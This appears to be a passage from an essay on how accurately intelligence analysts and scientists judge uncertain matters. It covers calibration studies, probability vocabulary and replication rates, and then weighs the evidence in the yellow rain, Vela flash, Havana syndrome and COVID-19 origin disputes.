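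Accuracy improved greatly over the period the average covers. According to the *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”*, analysts treated 14 claims as certain in 1957 and 1958, but only six were true, and most of the mistakes were false alarms. From 1960 to 1966, they treated 31 claims as certain, and 29 were true.

Miller thinks the estimates improved because the analysts learned from their failures. Spy satellites arrived at about the right time to explain this, but they mostly photographed countries other than those on which the estimates improved. However, many of the predictions made in 1957 covered ten years, so by 1960 the analysts could have known only part of the outcome. Sherman Kent headed the board responsible for these estimates, and *Beacon and Warning* (2018) calls his office's wider predictive record "decidedly mixed".

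Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, asked experienced analysts to read 41 American intelligence reports that gave no numerical probabilities and infer the probabilities they implied for 99 possible events. An internal prediction market, where intelligence staff bet points on the same events, was on average 11 percentage points closer to what happened than the probabilities inferred from the reports. The comparison somewhat favored the market, because the market prices came from the day the analysts answered, which was sometimes months after the reports were written.

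In *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts*, Manger and van der Weide (2025) scored 105 forecasts by trainees on a course for Dutch military analysts. The trainees' probabilities accounted for 24 per cent of the variation in outcomes, compared with 76 per cent for the Canadians. About a quarter of the trainees' forecasts gave an even chance, but only 28 per cent of those events happened. Some trainees had probably chosen 50 per cent to avoid committing themselves.

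### Officials who were too sure

In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) found the opposite of the Canadians' error. He surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 countries at four defence colleges and collected 63,130 judgments. Most were about facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

When officials gave a statement a 90 per cent chance of being true, it was true 57 per cent of the time. When they were completely certain that a statement was true or false, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, so they would have scored better by answering 50 per cent every time.

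They also tended to rate whatever they were asked about as too likely. Friedman asked some of them how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others the reverse. The average answers to such a pair should add up to about 100 per cent, but across 280 questions they added up to 110. An analyst asked only whether a factory makes weapons may likewise overestimate the chance that it does.

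Friedman and the Canadian researchers could both be right. The officials in Friedman's study gave quick answers on many subjects, and nearly three quarters of them were serving military personnel. The Canadian analysts wrote about regions they knew, consulted colleagues and had a manager review the result. A quiz can also make people look overconfident if it contains many surprising facts, though Friedman's officials were at least as overconfident when they made forecasts.

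Some officials first spent about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier groups had been. They scored 0.274 on average, compared with 0.291 for those who had not done the reading (lower is better). That is a good improvement for two minutes of reading, but the average was still worse than the score from answering 50 per cent every time.

### What "a serious possibility" means

A forecast cannot be scored if nobody knows what it meant. The 1951 estimate on Yugoslavia called an attack "a serious possibility". When a State Department official later asked Kent what odds he had in mind, Kent told him 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording with him what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

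Readers also disagree about what such phrases mean. In a test from the 1970s that Heuer reprinted, 23 NATO officers put numbers on them and agreed closely only on "better than even". In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote this meant about 30 per cent, but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were good.

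Kent proposed giving each phrase a fixed range, with "probable" meaning 63 to 87 per cent. Many services now do something similar, though their ranges differ. The American ones below come from Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for the American agencies:

| American term | Chance | Dutch armed forces' term | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote | under 5% |
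| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 5–10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 10–40% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Even chance | 40–60% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 60–90% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 90–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Confirmed | over 95% |

A Dutch officer could therefore call an event with an 85 per cent chance "likely", and an American reader would take that to mean 80 per cent at most.

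The directive also tells analysts to describe how good their sources are, explain what makes them uncertain, separate information from assumptions and consider alternatives. It distinguishes likelihood, which is the chance that something is true, from confidence, which depends on how good the evidence for that judgment is. Anyone can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads. An analyst who has one doubtful report about a coup might also say 50 per cent, but with low confidence, because the next report could change his mind completely.

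The directive forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence because readers confuse them. Writers can confuse them too. Stastny and Lehner made up a typical passage in which analysts "assess with moderate confidence" that a country will be more at risk of violence but never say how likely the violence is.

Fixed ranges help only if readers use them. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, found that the Canadian forecasts lost a substantial part of their accuracy if readers interpreted the words for themselves. They recommend printing the numbers. A standard vocabulary also doesn't improve the judgments it expresses. When Friedman had some officials answer in the American terms, the statements they called "almost certain" were true 68 per cent of the time.

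### How often scientific findings hold up

In the largest recent replication project, researchers retested 274 claims from 164 papers in the social and behavioural sciences published between 2009 and 2018. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that 151 of the claims, or 55 per cent, replicated successfully. A replication counted as successful if the new result was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it, and showed the same pattern as the original. The success rate falls to 49 per cent when each paper is given equal weight.

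The researchers also tried 13 definitions of success, which gave rates from 28.6 to 74.8 per cent. The effects were much smaller the second time. The median correlation, a measure of how closely two things go together on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.10.

This shrinkage makes the failures harder to interpret. The typical repeat study was big enough to detect an effect of the original size 99.6 per cent of the time. Reaching that rate for a correlation of 0.25 takes about 330 people. But if the true correlation is 0.10, a study of that size will detect it only about 44 per cent of the time. Some of the "failed" claims may therefore describe real effects that are smaller than the original papers reported.

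López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, concludes that one original study and one repeat often contain too little information to settle whether a finding has replicated. Combining the two, with a correction for bias in the original, gave evidence of some effect in 59 to 81 per cent of the pairs of studies, depending on the method.

Earlier projects defined successful replication in other ways. The New York Times (2026) reports that a team repeating 100 psychology papers matched the original results 39 per cent of the time. That figure reflects whether the replicators themselves judged that they had got the same result, while 36 per cent of the repeats were statistically significant. In cancer biology, fewer than half of the results from 50 experiments held up. In 2025 a network of Brazilian laboratories reported on repeats of 47 biomedical experiments, with success rates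 ranging from 15 to 45 per cent across five criteria.

Another kind of check repeats the calculations on the original data to see whether they produce the published numbers. In *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*, Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026) report that independent teams could fully reproduce 58 per cent of 64 recent psychology articles from the original authors' final data, but only 28 per cent from the raw data. An article can pass this check and still be wrong, because if its sample was unrepresentative by chance, repeating the calculations gives the same wrong answer.

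### Why 94 per cent and 55 per cent do not compare

Chance alone would produce a much higher success rate for the Canadian forecasts than for the social science claims, so their rates of 94 and 55 per cent do not show that intelligence analysts know more than scientists. Someone who guessed at random would put about half of all forecasts on the right side of 50 per cent. If a scientific claim is false and there is no effect at all, a repeat of the study will give a significant result in the claimed direction only about one time in 40. If all 274 claims had been false in this way, about seven would have succeeded by luck, whereas 151 did succeed.

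The two figures also use different standards of success. A clear enough forecast can be checked against what happened, whereas a repeated study only adds evidence and can itself be wrong. The researchers also repeated only positive results, which are more likely than others to be partly due to chance, while the Canadian analysts forecast both that events would happen and that they wouldn't.

The biggest difference between the two fields is in which conclusions are never shown to be right or wrong. Judgments about concealed facts often stay unresolved for decades, and the ones that do get resolved are not a fair sample. Suppose a counterintelligence service has named 100 people as spies, and half of them are. Over the years, 20 of the 50 real spies confess or are caught in the act, while only two of the 50 innocent people prove their innocence. The service was right in 20 of the 22 settled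 cases, or 91 per cent, and could not tell from its files that its true rate is 50 per cent.

American analysts found out how wrong they had been about Iraq's weapons only because an invasion let investigators search the country.

### Experience without answers

Intelligence officers often defend a judgment by citing their years of experience with the subject. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, agreed that experience produces reliable intuition only when the work has regular patterns and people find out whether they were right. Weather forecasters, who are well calibrated, get this feedback by the next day. An officer who judges whether informants are lying may not find out for twenty years, if ever.

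Some evidence suggests that experience helps. The senior Canadian analysts were better than the junior ones at telling which events would happen, scoring 95 per cent against 91 per cent on the measure that compares pairs of events. But there were only 15 analysts, and the weaker ones may have left before they became senior. The senior analysts were no better at judging how confident to be. Success at forecasting public events, which analysts can check in a newspaper, also does not show that anyone has learned to recognise a forged document or a planted source.

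An analyst's years of service are weak evidence that he is right about a hidden fact, unless someone has scored his answers to similar questions. Friedman says that every group he tested told him such feedback was new to them, and that American agencies have resisted collecting it for fear of exposing analysts to too much criticism.

The British government started a forecasting tournament called Cosmic Bazaar in April 2020. According to *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar*, it drew 1,300 forecasters from 41 departments and several allied countries, and ranks them by accuracy. Forecasters may use only public information, so the scores don't measure how well they judge secret reports.

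## Events that scientists and intelligence agencies both investigated

In four disputes since the 1970s, intelligence agencies and scientists have investigated the same event. People still disagree about what happened in each case, so there is no known answer against which to score either group's accuracy. Both groups have been internally divided in all four disputes.

### Yellow rain

From the mid-1970s, Hmong refugees from Laos arrived in Thailand with stories of aircraft dropping a substance, often yellow, that made people vomit, bleed and die. The Hmong had fought on the American side in the war in Laos, and the new communist government was attacking them. Refugees from Cambodia told similar stories. In September 1981 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, announced that the United States had physical evidence of toxin weapons. In his report to Congress the following March, he counted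 261 attacks and at least 6,504 deaths in Laos alone, and accused the Soviet Union of supplying the poison.

The intelligence evidence was mainly testimony from refugees, along with the account of a Lao pilot who had defected and said he had flown such missions. The physical evidence came from Chester Mirocha, a plant pathologist at the University of Minnesota. He found trichothecenes, poisons made by *Fusarium* moulds, on a leaf and stem from Cambodia, and later in other samples.

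The yellow spots were full of pollen. American officials suggested that the makers of the weapon had added it to help the poison lodge in the lungs. Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, found that the pollen came from plants that bees visit and that many grains had lost their protein, as they do when a bee digests them. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and the bee specialist Thomas Seeley proposed that the spots were the faeces of wild honeybees, which leave their nests in swarms to defecate. In Thailand in 1984, they stood under such a shower from bees flying too high to see easily. Chinese scientists had already given the same explanation for a yellow shower that fell in Jiangsu province in 1976.

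A weapons maker might add pollen, but would have no reason to use pollen that bees had already digested. The digested grains are therefore very strong evidence that the spots were bee faeces, but much weaker evidence about whether anyone attacked the Hmong, because a village can suffer an air raid and a shower of bee faeces in the same month, and frightened survivors may connect the two.

The bees do not explain Mirocha's toxins either. American, British and Swedish government laboratories found no toxins in dozens of other samples. Canadian investigators found traces in the blood of a few people in Thailand who had reported no attack, which suggests the toxins came from mouldy food. Mirocha's defenders replied that the toxins might have broken down before the other laboratories tested their samples.

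The testimony also became weaker. When Meselson showed bee droppings to Hmong refugees, most of them said the droppings were the poison. An American government team questioned refugees again between 1983 and 1985 and could not confirm the attacks. As R. V. Jones would have predicted, the witnesses were right that something had fallen. The first interviewers had looked for people who reported attacks and had not asked people from villages without reported attacks whether they had also seen yellow spots.

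The United States has never withdrawn the charge. In 2007 Rebecca Katz and Burton Singer reviewed a large set of declassified records and concluded that they strongly supported the claim that chemical or biological weapons were used, although no definite judgment was possible. Their conclusion and Meselson's could both be correct if somebody attacked the Hmong with a different chemical that left no yellow spots.

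An unexploded shell containing the toxin would have settled the matter. Fresh tissue from several victims, compared with samples from unaffected villages, might have settled it too. Laos and Vietnam controlled the sites and kept United Nations investigators out. But before Haig's speech, American officials could have collected leaves in peaceful parts of Thailand and found that the yellow spots appeared there too.

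### The flash of 22 September 1979

A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere flashes twice, because its shock wave briefly makes the air opaque and hides the fireball. The United States built its Vela satellites to look for this pattern. By September 1979 they had recorded 41 double flashes, all of which proved to be nuclear tests. Then Vela 6911 recorded another, from somewhere over the southern Atlantic or Indian Ocean, and no country admitted to a test. American officials suspected Israel or South Africa from the start, according to the podcast Skeptoid.

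The CIA asked a group of scientists to look at the signal. In October 1979 the group found that the signal was "consistent with detection of a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere" (Burr and Cohen, 2016, *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event*). President Carter's science adviser set up a larger panel of outside experts under Jack Ruina, an electrical engineer who had run the Pentagon's advanced research agency. In 1980 the panel concluded that the flash was probably not nuclear.

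Ruina's panel relied on a small discrepancy in the signal. The satellite's two light sensors gave inconsistent readings of the second pulse's brightness (Wright and De Geer, 2017, *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*). The readings should match for a distant explosion, but they might not if the light came from something close to the satellite. The panel therefore suggested that a tiny meteoroid had struck the satellite and knocked off debris, which reflected sunlight into the sensors. The panel was also troubled by the lack of other evidence. American aircraft had sampled the air and found no radioactive debris.

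Wright and De Geer think the meteoroid explanation is much less likely than the panel did. Solar panels covered most of the satellite's surface, and they faced in directions that would have sent much of the debris from an impact out of the sensors' view. The satellite was also old, and its sensors behaved abnormally in later tests, so an instrument fault could explain why they disagreed. Such a fault is about as likely whether the light came from a bomb or a meteoroid, so if it caused the disagreement, the disagreement is not evidence for either.

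*The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (De Geer and Wright, 2018) adds two other kinds of evidence. The thyroid glands of some Australian sheep contained iodine-131, a product of nuclear fission, and the sheep could have grazed where fallout from a test in the southern Indian Ocean landed. Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, so it had to come from recent fission. The US Navy's underwater microphones had also picked up sounds consistent with an explosion at sea.

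The sounds are stronger evidence of a test if they closely match the flash in time. Suppose a test had an 80 per cent chance of producing a detectable sound, and similar natural noises came from the same region once every ten days. If analysts accepted any such noise within the right hour, they would find one by chance about once in 240 tries, and a match would be about 190 times as likely with a test as without one. If they accepted any noise on the right day, a match would be about eight times as likely. Outsiders cannot check which figure is nearer the truth, because the acoustic data are still secret. De Geer and Wright had to work from declassified letters and reports that describe the data.

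The White House had reason to prefer the meteoroid explanation, since an Israeli test would have embarrassed Carter just after he had brokered peace between Israel and Egypt. Burr and Cohen report that a senior intelligence official called the panel's study a "whitewash". That does not make the panel wrong, but Carter wrote in his diary in February 1980 that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had tested a bomb.

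The published evidence now leans towards a nuclear test, but nobody has found debris that identifies a bomb, and no government has admitted carrying one out. South Africa, which gave up its nuclear weapons, said in 1993 that it had never tested one, and Israel does not discuss the subject.

A second satellite watching the same stretch of ocean would have ruled out the meteoroid explanation, because one meteoroid could not have hit both satellites. An aircraft that flew through the fallout in the first few days could have collected particles from the bomb. Only the United States could have provided either. The United States could still release the acoustic records, and Israel or South Africa could open its archives.

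### Havana syndrome

In late 2016, American diplomats and intelligence officers in Cuba began reporting strange sounds, dizziness, headaches and trouble thinking. Colleagues elsewhere later reported similar symptoms, bringing the total to more than 1,500 cases. Many of those affected believe that Russia attacked them with a device that emits pulses of radio energy.

Early medical evidence seemed to suggest an attack. In 2018 doctors at the University of Pennsylvania reported that 21 people from Havana had signs of a brain injury like concussion, though none had suffered a blow to the head. Critics noticed that the doctors had counted any score below the 40th percentile on a mental test as an impairment. By that standard, a healthy person has a 40 per cent chance of failing each test, and fewer than one healthy person in 100 would pass ten independent tests.

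Two biologists showed that a recording of the sounds from Havana matched the call of a Caribbean cricket. But a committee of the American National Academies concluded in 2020 that pulsed radio energy was the most plausible explanation for some of the symptoms, and a panel of experts working for the intelligence agencies said in 2022 that this energy could plausibly explain some cases.

The National Intelligence Council's *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents* (2023) gave the views of seven agencies on whether a foreign adversary was responsible. The National Intelligence Council's *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents, as of December 2024* (2025) revised them. The words in brackets are the agencies' confidence levels:

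| Agencies | March 2023 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Very unlikely (moderate to high) | Very unlikely (moderate to high) |
| Three | Very unlikely (moderate) | Very unlikely (moderate) |
| One | Unlikely (low) | Roughly even chance that a foreign actor used a novel weapon or prototype on a small number of those affected (low) |
| One | Unlikely (low) | Roughly even chance that a foreign actor has developed such a weapon, but unlikely to have used it in these cases (low) |

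The agencies use "very unlikely" to mean a 5 to 20 per cent chance, so even the most sceptical of them did not rule out an attack. The two agencies that changed their minds had seen reports that foreign research on directed energy was making progress. Two former intelligence officials told CNN that one of the two agencies was the National Security Agency.

Much of the disagreement was about how to interpret the failure to find an attacker. Investigators had looked into hundreds of incidents and linked none of them to an adversary, even in some important cases where they had comprehensive information about the location. But one agency objected in 2023 that American intelligence had failed to detect some of its adversaries' activities. Suppose two analysts start with even odds that an adversary was responsible. If one thinks the search had an 80 per cent chance of finding any attacker, its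 failure lowers her estimate to 17 per cent, or "very unlikely". If the other thinks it had a 40 per cent chance, the estimate falls only to 38 per cent, or "unlikely".

Better medical studies appeared in 2024. Researchers at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) scanned the brains of 81 affected people and 48 others and found no significant differences between the groups. In a companion study of 86 affected people, the patients had more trouble with balance, fatigue, depression and post-traumatic stress than a comparison group, but performed about the same on most other tests. These results are good evidence against an injury that most of the patients share, but the studies could easily have missed a few attacks among many ordinary illnesses. If 1 per cent of the reported cases were attacks, a random sample of 86 would have a 42 per cent chance of containing none, and a single real victim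 would barely change the group's average. Many patients also had their scans months after their symptoms began, when an injury might already have healed.

Agencies had encouraged staff to report anything unusual, as the Swedish General Staff did in 1946, which would have brought in reports of many unrelated illnesses. The 2025 assessment lists ways the majority could be wrong. One is that the important symptoms were hidden among more common ones. Another is that the first incidents had natural causes but gave an adversary the idea of building a device to harass people. In that case, proving what happened in Havana would not establish what happened later.

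In June 2026 the outgoing Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, withdrew both assessments. Lillis reports in *Gabbard rescinds Biden-era intel assessments that were skeptical about ‘Havana Syndrome’* that her office accused their drafters of leaving out relevant intelligence, suppressing other views and limiting collection to protect a conclusion that "relied on absence of evidence". If they did limit collection, the search was less likely to find an attacker, so its failure to find one is weaker evidence that there was none. Flaws in the assessments would still not be evidence that an attack took place. James Petrila, a former CIA lawyer, supported the withdrawal in The Steady State's *Tulsi’s Final Intelligence Failure* and expects a new inquiry to blame Russia, but he offers no new evidence that Russia was responsible.

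Her office also called the medical study ethically flawed. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya said people outside the institutes may have coerced some participants. He added that the study was still under way in 2023 and had not been designed to determine whether an adversary was responsible, according to New India Abroad's *NIH chief Bhattacharya welcomes retraction of Havana Syndrome assessment*. In 2023, one agency had only low confidence in the medical judgment because the NIH had not yet published its results.

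The American government still treats an attack as possible. Late in the Biden administration it secretly paid more than $10 million for a device that emits pulsed radio waves and contains some Russian parts. *Havana Syndrome Needs Laws With Teeth* (2026) recounts that in July 2026 the Pentagon said it had paid affected staff nearly $3 million and renamed its investigators the Directed Energy Bio-Effects team. The compensation shows that officials accept the illnesses are real, which the sceptical agencies had never denied. Two *60 Minutes* producers, Michael Rey and Oriana Zill de Granados, argue in a new book that a foreign power used an energy weapon and that parts of the government covered it up. WXXI News carried an interview with them on 2 December, *'The Havana Syndrome' authors detail mysterious attacks on U.S. diplomats and spies* (2026).

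The National Intelligence Council said in 2023 that it would reconsider if someone identified a device that caused these effects and that an adversary had in the field at the time. The purchased device would meet that test only if investigators could show both. A spy in the right foreign laboratory might provide the answer, or a radio detector in a victim's bedroom might. The State Department could have installed such a detector once the first reports came in, and it would need to be in place beforehand because a pulse of radio energy leaves no trace to find later.

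Movements may be easier to reconstruct. Biddle (2026), in *Company That Bragged It Could Track U.S. Spies Hired to Investigate*, reports that a firm that tracks mobile phones has joined a government task force on the syndrome. Finding the same foreign phone near several incidents would be a much better lead than another brain scan, provided investigators also checked how often such phones turn up where nobody fell ill.

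### The origin of COVID-19

Doctors in the Chinese city of Wuhan first noticed COVID-19 in December 2019. Some people think the virus passed to humans from a wild animal, probably at the Huanan market, where traders sold live mammals. Others think it escaped from a laboratory, and they most often name the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which collected and experimented on related bat viruses.

American agencies have never agreed on an answer. These are the positions they gave publicly in 2023, except for the CIA, which had been undecided until January 2025:

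| Agency | More likely origin | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council and four unnamed agencies | Natural exposure to an infected animal | Low |
| FBI | Laboratory | Moderate |
| Department of Energy | Laboratory | Low |
| CIA | Research-related | Low |
| One unnamed agency | Undecided | None given |

German newspapers reported in 2025 that Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had estimated in 2020 that the chance of a laboratory accident was 80 to 95 per cent. The evidence behind most of these judgments is secret. American agencies did disclose that several researchers at the Wuhan institute fell ill in the autumn of 2019, with symptoms consistent with COVID-19 but also with other illnesses. This is very weak evidence for a leak, since some people in any large workplace fall ill every autumn.

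Scientists have published far more. In 2022, Michael Worobey and colleagues mapped the homes of 155 of the earliest known patients and found them clustered around the market, including those of patients with no known connection to it. Chinese investigators had swabbed the market early in 2020, and some swabs from stalls that sold wildlife contained both the virus and DNA from raccoon dogs, which can catch it. This does not show that the animals were infected, because a sick trader could have contaminated the same stall. Nobody tested the market's raccoon dogs before they were removed, and nobody has found an infected animal from the supply chain.

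In 2003 scientists found a close relative of the first SARS virus in market animals within months of the outbreak's discovery. They have not made a similar find for SARS-CoV-2, which is some evidence against a natural origin, but weak evidence if the infected animals were already gone.

Both theories of how the Wuhan outbreak began require a coincidence. If the virus came from an animal, the outbreak happened to begin in a city with a leading laboratory for such viruses. If it came from the laboratory, the first known cluster happened to form around one of the few places in the city that sold suitable animals. Suppose, with invented figures, that an outbreak had a 3 per cent chance of starting in Wuhan if it was natural and 60 per cent if it came from a leak. Suppose also that the first cluster had a 40 per cent chance of forming around the market after a natural outbreak and 2 per cent after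 a leak. The city would then favour a leak by 20 to 1, and the market would favour a natural origin by the same ratio, so the two would cancel out.

Disagreements about the origin are often about those figures. Some early Chinese guidance told doctors to look for patients with a link to the market. Someone who thinks this guidance created the cluster might raise the chance of seeing it after a leak from 2 to 20 per cent, and the evidence would then favour a leak by 10 to 1. Worobey's group replies that the guidance cannot explain why patients without a link to the market also lived near it. Someone who thinks Wuhan's size and wildlife trade made it a likely place for a natural outbreak might raise the chance of one starting there from 3 to 15 per cent. With the original figure for the market, the evidence would then favour an animal origin by 5 to 1.

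In June 2025 a scientific advisory group of the World Health Organization said that the weight of the available evidence suggested the virus that causes COVID-19 had come from an animal, but that it could not rule out a laboratory origin. China had not given the group hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information about the work and safety of the city's laboratories. The White House had already announced on its web page *Lab Leak* (2025) that the virus came from a laboratory.

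On 18 June 2026 Gabbard's office released nearly 400 pages of records, including a May 2020 assessment by the US government's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The assessment found that all the conditions for an accidental release of a modified coronavirus had been present at the Wuhan institute, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe*. Livermore nevertheless gave natural and laboratory origins equal weight, according to The Statesman's *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified COVID-19 files alleging Fauci shaped virus-origin assessments*. These findings are consistent, since the conditions for an accident can exist without an accident happening.

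Gabbard also accused Anthony Fauci, who had headed the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, of funding the research that started the pandemic, influencing the agencies' assessments and lying to Congress. Fauci has denied funding such research or misleading Congress. IBTimes UK's *Tulsi Gabbard Spends Her Final Hours as Spy Chief Accusing Fauci* (2026) calls the documents real but the science far less settled than her office's headline implied. Even proof that an official had discouraged talk of a leak would be weak evidence that one happened, because an official who feared blame might discourage such talk without knowing whether there had been a leak.

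Kamb (2026), in *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records*, reports that a retired CIA officer who helped review the intelligence on COVID's origins disputes the government's claim that it cannot release more. The officer says the reports were still readable after censors had removed the sensitive parts.

The best evidence of how Covid-19 began was in China. Local officials could have ordered tests on the Huanan market's animals in December 2019, which might have found the virus. The Wuhan Institute of Virology's notebooks, freezers and virus database could show whether it had the virus or a close ancestor before the outbreak, and stored blood from its staff could show whether any of them had caught it early. An American spy might have been able to copy the notebooks. Scientists abroad can still look for an ancestor of the virus in wild or farmed animals, but even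 a close match would not establish whether a trader or a researcher had brought it to Wuhan.

### Which institution should judge

Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Intelligence Analysis Is Not Scientific Investigation*, a blog post about COVID-19 and Havana syndrome, argues against relying on the intelligence agencies. They depend on the credibility of sources and keep much of their reasoning secret, whereas scientists depend on data and argue in public. The writer sees no reason to trust the FBI's view of COVID-19, which the bureau gave without explanation, and recalls that it botched its investigation of the 2001 anthrax letters. The FBI spent years pursuing the wrong scientist, then blamed another, Bruce Ivins, who killed himself before any trial. A committee of the National Academies later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

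The yellow rain case supports this argument. Haig made his accusation after Mirocha had found toxins in a single leaf and stem sample, before other scientists could check the result. Botanists and bee specialists then found the pollen's likely source within about two years. Honest refugees described bee faeces as poison, so an agency that checks only whether refugees are honest will not discover what the substance was.

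The contrast is too sharp, though, because the agencies employ scientists, and the government laboratories that failed to find toxins in the yellow samples did good science. Their negative results had little effect at first because few people knew about them. Publishing them would have corrected the mistake sooner, whichever institution had made it.

Defenders of the agencies reply that scientists can study only what somebody lets them see. The maps of early COVID-19 patients depend on records that Chinese officials chose to collect and share. Wright and De Geer did careful work on the Vela flash without access to the acoustic data. An agent or an intercepted message might reveal decisive evidence that is being kept secret, even when a better statistical method would not.

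They also point out that scientists can share interests with the people under investigation. A leak from Wuhan would bring tighter rules and less money for virologists everywhere. Peter Daszak, whose organisation had passed American funds to the Wuhan institute, helped organise a letter to *The Lancet* in February 2020 condemning theories that the virus did not have a natural origin. He later joined the World Health Organization's mission to Wuhan. When American intelligence officials looked for outside reviewers in July 2021, they rejected Fauci because people would see a conflict of interest, according to the Washington Times (2026). Emails released by Gabbard's office (ODNI, 2026) show that one official also thought James Clapper, a former Director of National Intelligence, was too politically "hot".

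Governments also have an interest in what investigations conclude. Haig's accusation suited a government that distrusted arms treaties with Moscow, and the meteoroid explanation for Vela suited Carter. Such an interest is a good reason to have someone else check the work, but it does not show which conclusion the evidence supports. Experts with access to secret data can also disagree, as the CIA's scientists and Ruina's panel did about Vela.

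Meselson's other famous investigation shows how the two kinds of evidence can support each other. In April 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. American intelligence suspected a leak from a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and in the 1980s Meselson found their explanation plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he took a team to the city. They asked families where each victim had been in the days before falling ill and marked the places on a map. Most lay in a narrow strip running downwind from the military laboratory, and animals had died in villages farther along the same line.

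The suspicion was correct, but Western scientists could not establish it until Russia let them in. They also needed victims' tissue that two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had hidden when the KGB confiscated the hospital records. The tissue showed damage typical of inhaling anthrax rather than eating it.
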